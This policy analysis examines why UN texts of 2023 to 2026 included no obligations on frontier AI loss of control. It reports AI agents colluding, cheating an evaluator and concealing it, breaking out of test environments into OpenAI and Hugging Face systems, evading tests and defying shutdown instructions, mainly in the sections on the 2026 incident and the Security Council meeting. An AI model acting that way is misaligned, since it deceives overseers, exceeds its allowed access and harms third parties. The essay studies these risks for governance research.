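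A larger coalition would have helped much less to win obligations. Wide support among developing countries did not produce the global AI fund, and well-organised human rights coalitions won no prohibitions. Sixty more supporters for a licensing system would not have changed the American position.

The other obstacles also seem to have kept the coalition small. Most governments cared more about access to AI, and the Biden administration preferred to handle frontier risk among allies. A British minister who wanted American laboratories to take part in talks in 2023 had good reason to invite them to Bletchley Park instead of starting a negotiation among 193 states.

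The speed of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal can support either reading. Støre was still sounding out other leaders in the middle of September and had 22 names by the 21st. If a week or so of calls and text messages could achieve that, the advocates may have missed an opportunity in 2024 because nobody made the calls. But Støre was calling after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and while Anthropic's own staff were issuing public warnings, whereas in 2024 he could have cited little except forecasts.

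Finland's record favours the second reading. Its foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, opened the advocates' event in New York in September 2025, so they already had access to her government. The president signed a year later, after the break-outs. More lobbyists in New York might have got a sentence on loss of control into a draft, but they could hardly have recruited most of these leaders before there was an incident to cite.

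## The view that the science was too unsettled

When Finland and Norway collected signatures in September 2026, they could point to AI agents that had broken out of a company's test environments. For most of the three years before, advocates had only forecasts, laboratory results and the opinions of scientists who disagreed with one another. A diplomat with no stake in the dispute could reasonably want a finding that most experts accepted before agreeing to a sentence on loss of control. On this view, UN texts have gaps because the evidence was incomplete.

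### Why diplomats want an agreed finding first

Few delegates who negotiate AI texts can judge a technical argument. If one delegation cites Yoshua Bengio and another cites a professor who thinks extinction is science fiction, nobody at the table can tell who is right, and each side keeps the wording its government prefers. An assessment by experts from every region can settle such a dispute before the talks begin. Annalena Baerbock told the General Assembly in June 2026 that states needed the kind of assessment "that separates evidence from speculation", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

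The model for a UN scientific panel on AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its scientists review published research and draft a report, governments and outside experts comment on the drafts, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. A government that has approved a sentence can hardly dispute it later in treaty talks. The climate panel's 1990 and 1995 reports each came two years before a climate treaty, and the second found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. When the UN's Advisory Body proposed a similar group for AI, The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) described the climate panel's reports as the last word on their subject.

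Scientific agreement does not guarantee action, however. In July 2026 an AFP reporter told the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel on AI that the climate panel had spent its early years explaining the science and that "it didn't work", according to a United Nations transcript.

### Why AI is harder to assess than the climate

Climate scientists could build on nineteenth-century physics and on carbon dioxide measurements dating back to 1958. No comparable theory predicts what a more powerful AI model will be able to do, or whether it will follow instructions. The advocates were mostly worried about systems nobody had built yet, and no experiment on a 2023 chatbot could prove them right or wrong.

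Anyone with the right instrument can also measure the air, whereas frontier models run on company servers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains in its preliminary report that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The panel wrote that without independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

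AI also changes substantially in the time a UN report usually takes to write. The climate panel's assessment cycles last six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be very hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The Scientific Panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May 2026. Co-chair Maria Ressa said that by the launch on 1 July, May already felt like a while ago.

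Testing is also a problem because some models can recognise when they are being tested and may then hide what they can do. Evaluators of frontier models can therefore no longer assume that a good result will hold once people use the system.

### How far experts disagreed in 2023 and 2024

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues ran the main survey of AI researchers from this period in autumn 2023. They received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those they had contacted. One question was how likely respondents thought it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that bad.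 Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

The answers were rough impressions. Another version of the question asked only about extinction or loss of power caused by human inability to control AI systems. Its median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader question, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Different groups answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but a government could hardly treat either number as a measurement.

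The field's best-known scientists were divided too. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. In May 2023 Bengio and Hinton signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, then at Meta, publicly ridiculed the idea that AI would take over the world.

In May 2024, the UN Advisory Body asked 348 experts only about the following 18 months, and fewer than half were concerned about unintended autonomous action by AI, including loss of control. This result is compatible with the survey, since a researcher can expect no loss of control within 18 months and still think it possible in later decades. But a minister who read the Advisory Body's report would have concluded that most experts were worried about something else.

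The disagreement persisted into the talks on the Scientific Panel's mandate. The first full edition of the international AI safety report, which Bengio chaired, appeared in January 2025. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the report found that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its potential severity. Anyone who opposed strong language on loss of control at the UN that spring could cite an authoritative summary of the experts' disagreement.

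### What the safety report of 2026 treated as agreed and disputed

More than 100 experts contributed to the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), which came out in February. The UN, the European Union, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) and 29 countries each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the writers had full control over the content.

They treated several points about existing systems as established. AI had improved quickly at mathematics, coding and working without supervision, though it still failed at some simple tasks. Reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in the tests. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

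Most of the disputes were about the future. According to the report, progress could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or speed up sharply by 2030. Economists disagreed about the effect on jobs. Experts still disagreed about how likely humans were to lose control of AI, though the report concluded that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities needed for this to happen.

Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", but that researchers had now seen early signs of deception and cheating in some frontier models. Governments therefore had evidence of the behaviour that worried the advocates, but no agreement yet on how dangerous it was.

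### The Scientific Panel's preliminary report of July 2026

The Scientific Panel was more direct than any text that states had adopted. It wrote in its preliminary report that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It added that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and that some systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

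The members stated as fact that current control methods are inadequate, but wrote only that catastrophe "may" follow. At the launch, Bengio said that some researchers thought progress had reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence of this. He said others expected AI that improves its own successors, and some people at AI companies thought this might be only 18 months to two years away. He called himself agnostic but warned that societies were unprepared for rapid progress.

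Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. She said it was the minimum that all 40 members agreed on. The report's own disclaimer describes only a broad consensus, and members are not expected to endorse every point. Even so, the Panel includes two Americans, two Chinese experts and a Russian, and its report used the word "catastrophic", which those three governments had never put into an Assembly resolution on AI. The members served in a personal capacity, which made this much easier for them than for diplomats.

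The members also listed subjects on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on productivity and employment, how well existing governance measures work, and the misuse of AI for biological weapons. They wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make such weapons, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. That is awkward for the advocates, because a ban on using AI to develop such weapons was among the requests that governments could most easily accept. The list does not include loss of control, though it gives only examples.

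The Panel's agreement with the international safety report is not entirely independent confirmation. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel cites the report for several of its general claims, including that developers hold most of the evidence on safety. A sceptic could fairly ask for a test independent of both groups.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A real case came to light within weeks. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations communicated with one another when they were supposed to work separately. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

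*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice the intrusion by its agents for several days. Hugging Face reported the intrusion first, and OpenAI confirmed five days later, on 21 July, that its agents were responsible. This illustrates the problem with evidence that only companies hold. If the agents had damaged nothing outside OpenAI, governments would have depended on the company to tell them about the intrusion.

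People drew very different conclusions from the same facts. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and considers AI the world's most pressing problem, wrote in *'Warning shots' for AI* that once-theoretical arguments were "now being borne out by reality". It thinks that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, but acknowledges that the incidents so far have done no significant damage. Dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia responded to the same facts by forming an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyberdefence. Many advocates would have preferred fewer powerful open models, since users can sometimes remove the models' safeguards.

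### The brief of 21 September on AI agents

The Scientific Panel published its own reading of the incident two days before the Security Council met on frontier AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release on the brief, quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control:

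- a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended;
- the capability to pursue it;
- an environment that allows it.

He said that all three had come together that summer in a real system and not in a laboratory.

The Panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. As agents become more capable, they may also get better at finding loopholes. Stopping this particular activity did not show that people would keep control of stronger systems. The members drew an immediate lesson from OpenAI's failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices, but they called the training problem more serious.

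They declined to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. They recorded that some experts find extinction plausible, that others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. The disagreement of 2023 therefore remained, although both sides now had an actual incident to discuss.

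Whether the incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. The international safety report uses the term only when there is no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude a break-in that people stopped. The Panel's broader definition requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and OpenAI had not reliably constrained its agents. A diplomat who wanted to write "loss of control" into a resolution would have to choose between these definitions, and so decide whether the text described something that had already begun or something still hypothetical.

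The brief appeared only two months after OpenAI's admission, as an advance unedited version. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. This lighter review makes them useful in a fast-moving field but easier for a reluctant government to dismiss.

### The charge that the Panel hides human responsibility

Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but object to how the Panel explains the danger. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects first to the Panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives". The definition in the Panel's preliminary report refers to machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention a human designer. Salvaggio thinks such language directs policymakers' attention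 to what a system can do and away from the people who built it. He adds that warnings of extinction work as free advertising for AI companies.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) apply a similar argument to the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Virginia Dignum knew the process from serving on the UN's Advisory Body on AI. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result rather than a malfunction. They also object to treating the text agents produce as a record of motives, because they regard it only as plausible output given the training data and the context.

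The Panel had anticipated part of this. It explains in the brief that words like "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It also emphasises in the preliminary report that private companies decide on safeguards and release. But it spent more of the brief on the agents than on the managers who set them to work. This is a weakness for a government that wants to know whom to hold liable.

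The two explanations are compatible. If a chemical plant explodes, investigators can study the reaction and prosecutors can charge the owner, and both will help prevent another explosion. Even if an agent has no intentions, its maker needs to know why training produced an agent that conceals what it does. The Panel also mentions limits to liability. A court would have to establish what caused the damage and what counts as reasonable care, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay.

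Tucker and colleagues argue that corporate misconduct gives governments sufficient grounds to act without relying on a contested theory of catastrophe. If they are right, scientific disagreement about extinction was never a good reason for the UN to do nothing about testing, security or incident reporting.

### Doubts about the Panel's independence

An agreed finding persuades governments only if they trust the people who wrote it. Governments had argued over how much influence they should have on the Panel, but nearly all agreed that it needed protection from the technology industry. Yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic.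 It is hard to guess which way any bias would run, since a company employee might play down a danger that a donor to safety research would emphasise.

Governments could influence the Panel in less visible ways. The Assembly appoints the Panel's members, and in June 2026 Bengio had to ask the Assembly for money for more in-person meetings. The founding resolution does not explain how the Panel should write its rules of procedure. On the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of member states decides such matters, including the policy on conflicts of interest. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel's members had felt the pull of governments and of a field that industry largely funds, and had "held the line".

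According to the press release, the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. This let the members publish a word like "catastrophic". Bengio defended the separation by pointing to the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries, which he thought had mixed truth with preferences. But the separation also means that no state has accepted the AI Panel's conclusions, so a delegation can praise its independence and still reject its findings when negotiating a resolution.

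### Did governments lack evidence, or did they prefer to wait?

The timing gives some support to the view that unsettled science was the obstacle. In 2023 and 2024 experts disagreed widely and no serious incident had occurred. The Assembly had adopted its main texts on civilian AI by August 2025, almost a year before the public heard about OpenAI's agents. After they had an incident to cite, presidents and prime ministers who had said little about loss of control signed an appeal to keep frontier AI under human control.

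Governments have often acted on science that was far from settled. In its first report, in 1990, the climate panel expected that it would take another decade or more to detect a stronger greenhouse effect unequivocally. States adopted the climate convention anyway, and wrote into it that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be used to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The first countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

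The 28 governments at the Bletchley Park summit described harm from frontier AI models as potentially "catastrophic" within weeks of the survey that showed researchers so divided, so uncertainty did not prevent governments from naming the danger. The Assembly could also have recorded the disagreement by noting that some experts consider loss of control a serious risk and others do not. That would have been accurate in 2024 and would not have required any government to take a side.

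The negotiators' cuts are even harder to explain by a lack of evidence. Earlier drafts included frequent reports, early warnings and an explicit instruction to assess what AI can do. Governments that wanted to know more should have welcomed these provisions, but negotiators removed them all. Some delegations may have thought them too expensive or premature, though the records do not give their reasons. The cuts still left governments with less evidence, and a lack of evidence could justify waiting.

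Scientific uncertainty is thus a good explanation for why states did not agree to licences or bans in 2024, since these would have imposed large costs based on disputed forecasts, but it does not explain well why there was not even one cautious sentence.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but AI develops so fast that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to act on. Ressa warned that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without any.

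A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the timing of proof matters. Suppose that a government loses 1 unit by taking precautions and 100 in a catastrophe, and that precautions always work if taken in time. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, and *q* the probability that proof of a real danger arrives too late. A government that acts now loses 1. If it waits, it loses nothing if there is no danger, 1 if proof of a real danger comes in time, and 100 if the proof comes too late, so its expected loss is *p* × (100*q* + 1 − *q*).

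| Probability that the danger is real | Cost of waiting if proof always comes in time | Cost if proof is too late in a quarter of cases | Cost if proof is too late in half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.29 | 2.53 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 5.15 | 10.10 |

Waiting is better wherever the figure is below 1. A government that accepts the researchers' median of 5 per cent should wait if it is confident of getting proof in time, and should act now if the chance of proof coming too late is above about 19 per cent. At 1 per cent, waiting is better in every column. Two careful governments could therefore read the same survey and reach opposite conclusions.

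The calculation leaves out the possibility that precautions fail and the disagreement among governments about their drawbacks. With precautions in place, the United States could lose its lead over China, and a developing country might lose access to open models. The calculation also leaves out that waiting can make later action harder if companies and armed forces come to depend on the systems in question.

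Governments that want more evidence can agree in advance on which findings would make them act. The Advisory Body took a step toward this in 2024 by listing developments that might justify an international agency, such as the prospect of uncontrollable AI. The Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI contain no such list, so governments waiting for proof never had to specify what they would accept.

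## Which explanations fit the events of 2023 to 2026

The six explanations for the advocates' results all have some evidence behind them, and several could be true at once. One way to compare them is to ask what each would have led an observer to expect in advance. Three facts are useful for this:

- In 2023 and 2024 the General Assembly's texts on AI did not mention catastrophic risk.
- In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel but gave it no power to prescribe anything.
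- In 2026 attention to frontier AI surged, but no obligation followed.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Wording, 2023–2024 | Scientific Panel, 2025 | Attention and obligations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of a Western and industry agenda | Developing countries object to language on catastrophic risk | They welcome a panel on which they have seats | They resist limits that a few countries control |
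| Priority of development and human rights | A brief mention of catastrophic risk, far down the text | A panel that studies benefits as well as dangers | Speeches mostly about access and present harms |
| Consensus drafting | Drafts contain the language and negotiators remove it | A vague mandate that every state can accept | Strong speeches but weak joint texts |
| United States opposition | Better results while Washington cooperates | Washington resists the Panel from the start | No obligations, whatever other states want |
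| Small coalition | No government proposes the language | A panel only if other states want one for their own reasons | Stronger texts as the coalition grows |
| Unsettled science | A cautious sentence that records the experts' disagreement | A panel with strong powers to gather evidence | Governments move towards rules after real incidents |

The wording of the 2023 and 2024 UN texts counts against two of these explanations. American opposition cannot easily explain why a resolution that the United States drafted does not mention frontier AI risk. Unsettled science does not easily explain the omission either, because the resolution could have included a sentence recording the disagreement.

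Consensus drafting is a better explanation, but it explains only why negotiators removed safety language. It doesn't explain the lack of a warning of catastrophe, because no draft contained one. Most of the recorded complaints from developing countries came too late to explain these texts. The priority given to development explains why catastrophe would rank low among the concerns, but not why it is missing entirely.

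The explanation that the coalition was small fits these years best, because no government seems to have proposed language on loss of control. But the records may not show every attempt. A diplomat may have raised the issue privately, heard that it would never pass and dropped it, which would leave the same records as if nobody had cared.

Consensus drafting fits the Panel's case best. States disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the experts and settled on an independent body with a cautious mandate. Unsettled science fits worst, since governments that wanted evidence had no reason to cut early warnings. The United States let the Panel's founding resolution pass and did not attack it until six months later.

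Nearly every explanation predicts the lack of obligations in 2026, so that fact does little to help choose between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone considers two explanations equally likely. If the chance of no obligations is 90 per cent under the first and 80 per cent under the second, seeing none raises the first explanation's probability from 50 to only 53 per cent. A fact with a 60 per cent chance under the first and a 10 per cent chance under the second would raise it to 86 per cent. The cutting of early warnings is closer to this kind of fact, so it is more useful for choosing between consensus drafting and unsettled science as explanations.

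Any comparison of these explanations is rough, because nobody can rerun 2024 with twice as many advocates or a different government in Washington. The causes also overlap. Consensus decision-making gives an American objection much of its force, and the priorities of developing countries helped keep the coalition small.

Public statements are an uncertain guide to motives too. At a conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026, the head of Russia's delegation reportedly insisted he had no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to negotiations. Other delegates suspected this was a tactic, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). If diplomats in the same building could not tell, outsiders should be cautious about inferring motives from speeches.

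### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Council's meeting on frontier AI is the best single test, because several of the obstacles had weakened by then. France could call the meeting because it held the Council's monthly rotating presidency that September.

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explained his reasons a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He cited serious accidents that summer with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that had promised to make their models more secure. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, several versions of Anthropic's Claude that were not supposed to have internet access had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every accident, and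 he considered the risk serious enough for the Council.

In the chamber, he compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when governments had to regulate a new technology to benefit from it and avoid the worst outcomes, according to AsiaOne. Xinhua's Chinese service reported that he also said AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them, and that he urged states to write common rules within the UN.

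Earlier Council discussions had covered other aspects of AI. In December 2023, for example, Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an informal meeting on hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report.

#### What the four speakers asked for

Yoshua Bengio told the ambassadors that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. He said that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating, actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human."

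Bengio also answered two common objections, according to Stanciuc. He acknowledged that many people think the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the behaviour. He answered the companies' argument that competition traps them in a race by saying that they had chosen to race: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He reminded the Council that rival countries had sometimes cooperated when a powerful new technology appeared, as Reuters reported. He wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to share newly found vulnerabilities.

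Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity. He also described its benefits, including a molecular machine that Anthropic had announced, which might become a tool for gene therapy. He had the most structured programme of the four, with a narrow ban, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a verification system that would let states check what models can do and whether others keep their commitments.

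Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had suffered the July break-in, disagreed with the others about what to emphasize. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access: attackers might have stronger AI than defenders, and a handful of companies and countries might have far more of it than all the others. According to Xinhua, he warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. He wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

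| Request | Who made it | What it would require | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI incidents | Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue | Agreed definitions and a shared system | Xinhua |
| Common standards for testing or measuring models | Altman and Amodei | Technical agreement among governments and companies | Xinhua |
| Verification of capabilities and commitments | Amodei | Access to laboratories or their models | Xinhua |
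| Ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | A treaty or a Council decision to bind states | Xinhua |
| Licensing of frontier AI | Bengio | National laws, or a treaty that requires them | Stanciuc |

All four experts wanted the world to learn more about incidents, but only Bengio asked for licences. His proposal fits poorly with Delangue's wish to spread AI through open-source tools, since a licence means little once anyone can copy a model. A government that wanted to do very little could therefore endorse incident reporting and truthfully say it had listened to the experts.

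#### How the members responded

Britain gave the speakers the warmest support. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and its makers are transparent, and must get better at preventing accidents. A year earlier, Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy had told the Council that "superintelligence is on the horizon", in a speech published as *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*. But Britain now planned to act through the G20 rather than the UN. Miliband promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards.

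Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI, but said that states should decide on those controls nationally and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. These conditions would rule out an international licensing agency and give Russia a veto over any outcome of the talks. The United States rejected new global governance. China called for open-source models and warned against technological blocs. DR Congo and Pakistan objected to rules made by a few, and Liberia warned against hesitation.

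France and Britain, two of the five permanent members, thus wanted international rules. The United States and Russia opposed them, and China did not commit itself. Among the ten elected members, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia had signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal two days before. With France and Britain, that made five openly favourable governments, but a Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Pakistan and Liberia might have supported a mild text. The veto was the largest obstacle to a resolution, but supporters had not shown they had nine votes either.

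No resolution or presidential statement appears to have followed. France had convened a briefing, a format that does not require members to agree on anything. *Aware but Unwired*, from the Center on International Cooperation, reports that the Council had also held an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September, and that it has issued statements on the subject as well as debating it. Barrot called the September meeting the first step in a regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible, an optimistic description of a meeting that appears to have produced no text.

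### Which obstacles had weakened

By September 2026 the advocates had a real incident to cite, so the lack of evidence was a weaker excuse. Their coalition had grown to include presidents and prime ministers from several regions. Because the Security Council's mandate is peace and security, they could discuss mass harm there without competing with requests for computing centres. The Council also does not need to draft by consensus among 193 states. Its fifteen members can pass a binding resolution over six objections, provided none comes from a permanent member.

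American opposition had grown, and Russia's position had not softened. Developing countries still worried about who would write the rules. If evidence, numbers and procedure had been the main barriers to obligations, there would probably have been at least a draft resolution that September. Its absence suggests that the main barrier was the permanent members, and not only the United States.

The obvious objection is that the Council had little time, since the meeting took place only two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Stimson Center wrote after the 2025 debate that AI evolves faster than diplomatic consensus can form. But the Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. This shows that the Council's procedures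 allow a fast response, but not that it should have moved as fast on AI, because the 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and the July break-in killed nobody.

A closer precedent is resolution 1540 of 2004, in which the Council obliged all states to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from making nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That duty already covers someone who uses a chatbot to build a pathogen. Amodei's proposed ban would therefore have added little for individuals and groups, though it could have placed new duties on AI developers. The Council could have applied the existing duty to AI with almost no burden on any member. It apparently did not try, which suggests that even undemanding measures had no sponsor, so the small-coalition explanation remains possible for 2026.

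Consensus on AI was also breaking down in the General Assembly. On 25 November its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

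This vote shows that a group of states can pass an AI text over the objections of the richest members. It also suggests that the United States was less isolated than it had seemed, because the 57 opponents included governments that had supported the Scientific Panel nine months earlier. The advocates could therefore, in principle, seek a majority for a sentence on loss of control, but many of the governments most worried about frontier AI are European, and they lost this vote.

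### The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Campaigners against lethal autonomous weapons had much of what the frontier risk advocates lacked. Their campaign had run since 2013 and had government champions, a clear request and support in every region. It still had not won obligations, which suggests that a wide coalition is not enough to win them.

Developing countries were among the leaders of the push for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Pakistan called for a ban in 2013. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty at a conference in Costa Rica, and West African states did the same in Freetown in April 2024. India was an exception. In December 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4.

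The second resolution passed by a larger majority, 166 to 3, in December 2024, and 163 states supported the 2026 resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and against in 2025. These resolutions kept autonomous weapons on the agenda and provided for reports and consultations, but they could not forbid any army to use them.

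UN Secretary-General Guterres also supported the campaigners. In the Security Council in September 2025, he repeated his call for a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to the UN record.

The talks that could have produced one took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out, also by consensus, what an agreement might contain, without deciding its legal form in advance. The Netherlands chaired the group, wrote a draft and revised it after each session. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states thought so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

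The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That was more than three-quarters of the 128 participants. In a video message, Guterres urged them to negotiate a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

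Løvold followed how the main sentence changed over the week:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
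| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"; "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday and reportedly rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" on the last night. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have two years to draft it, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), so Guterres's deadline was going to pass without a treaty. The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, which CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

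This history shows the effect of the consensus rule more clearly than the drafts of the AI texts do, because the objectors are known and the words they removed had majority support. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on frontier AI, blamed the convention's consensus principle for "an empty agreement". But a different voting rule would have solved only part of the problem. In 1997 governments frustrated with the same convention wrote a landmine treaty outside it. Many armies gave up landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would likewise leave out the countries that matter most.

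The campaigners did not lack evidence. Armies already use increasingly autonomous drones in several wars. Kentaro Toyama, an information technology professor, told the Associated Press that a Russian drone had seemingly chosen a target by itself in August 2026 and killed three Ukrainians. Distrust of a Western agenda does not explain the result either, since many of the treaty's strongest supporters were developing countries.

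The comparison therefore weakens the idea that frontier risk advocates would have won obligations if they had had more supporters. With more support they might still have won better wording, because a large coalition did win repeated votes in the Assembly. Frontier AI might also be easier to regulate than weapons. A weapons treaty restricts what governments do with their own armies, often during a war, while rules on frontier AI would fall mainly on companies, and the heads of two leading companies have asked for some such rules. But far fewer states have a stake in producing frontier AI, so the refusal of one or two matters much more.

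### Whether states rejected the risk or the remedy

Most governments that publicly resisted the advocates objected to a proposed remedy. In the Council, Russia accepted the need for human control but wanted it to remain a national matter. The United States and Pakistan also objected to particular forms of control. If these speeches are sincere, better evidence of danger will do little to change these governments' positions, and the advocates need proposals that leave more control with each state.

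Opposition to the proposed remedies is a weaker explanation for the 2024 texts. They did not include even a sentence recognising the risk of loss of control, which would not have imposed a remedy on anyone. Governments may have seen such a sentence as a first step towards licences, or they may not have taken the risk seriously enough to write one. There has been no vote on a sentence that recognised the risk and expressly left the response to each state. Such a vote would help to distinguish between the two explanations, because support from most governments would mean that they had objected to the remedy.

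### Whether Washington or the UN's rules bind first

The main obstacle to binding obligations is the need for consent from the United States and, close behind it, from China and Russia. Without that consent, removing the other obstacles would change nothing. Even if every UN body decided by majority vote, American laboratories would still be under American law. If the US government were willing to regulate them, it would not need the UN to do so.

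Wording is a different case because an Assembly majority can adopt a sentence over American objections, as the votes on autonomous weapons and the November draft on AI governance show. So neither Washington nor the formal rules prevented a text on catastrophic risk. The obstacles were states' preference for consensus, which they had chosen and could give up, and the lack of a government willing to put a proposal to a vote.

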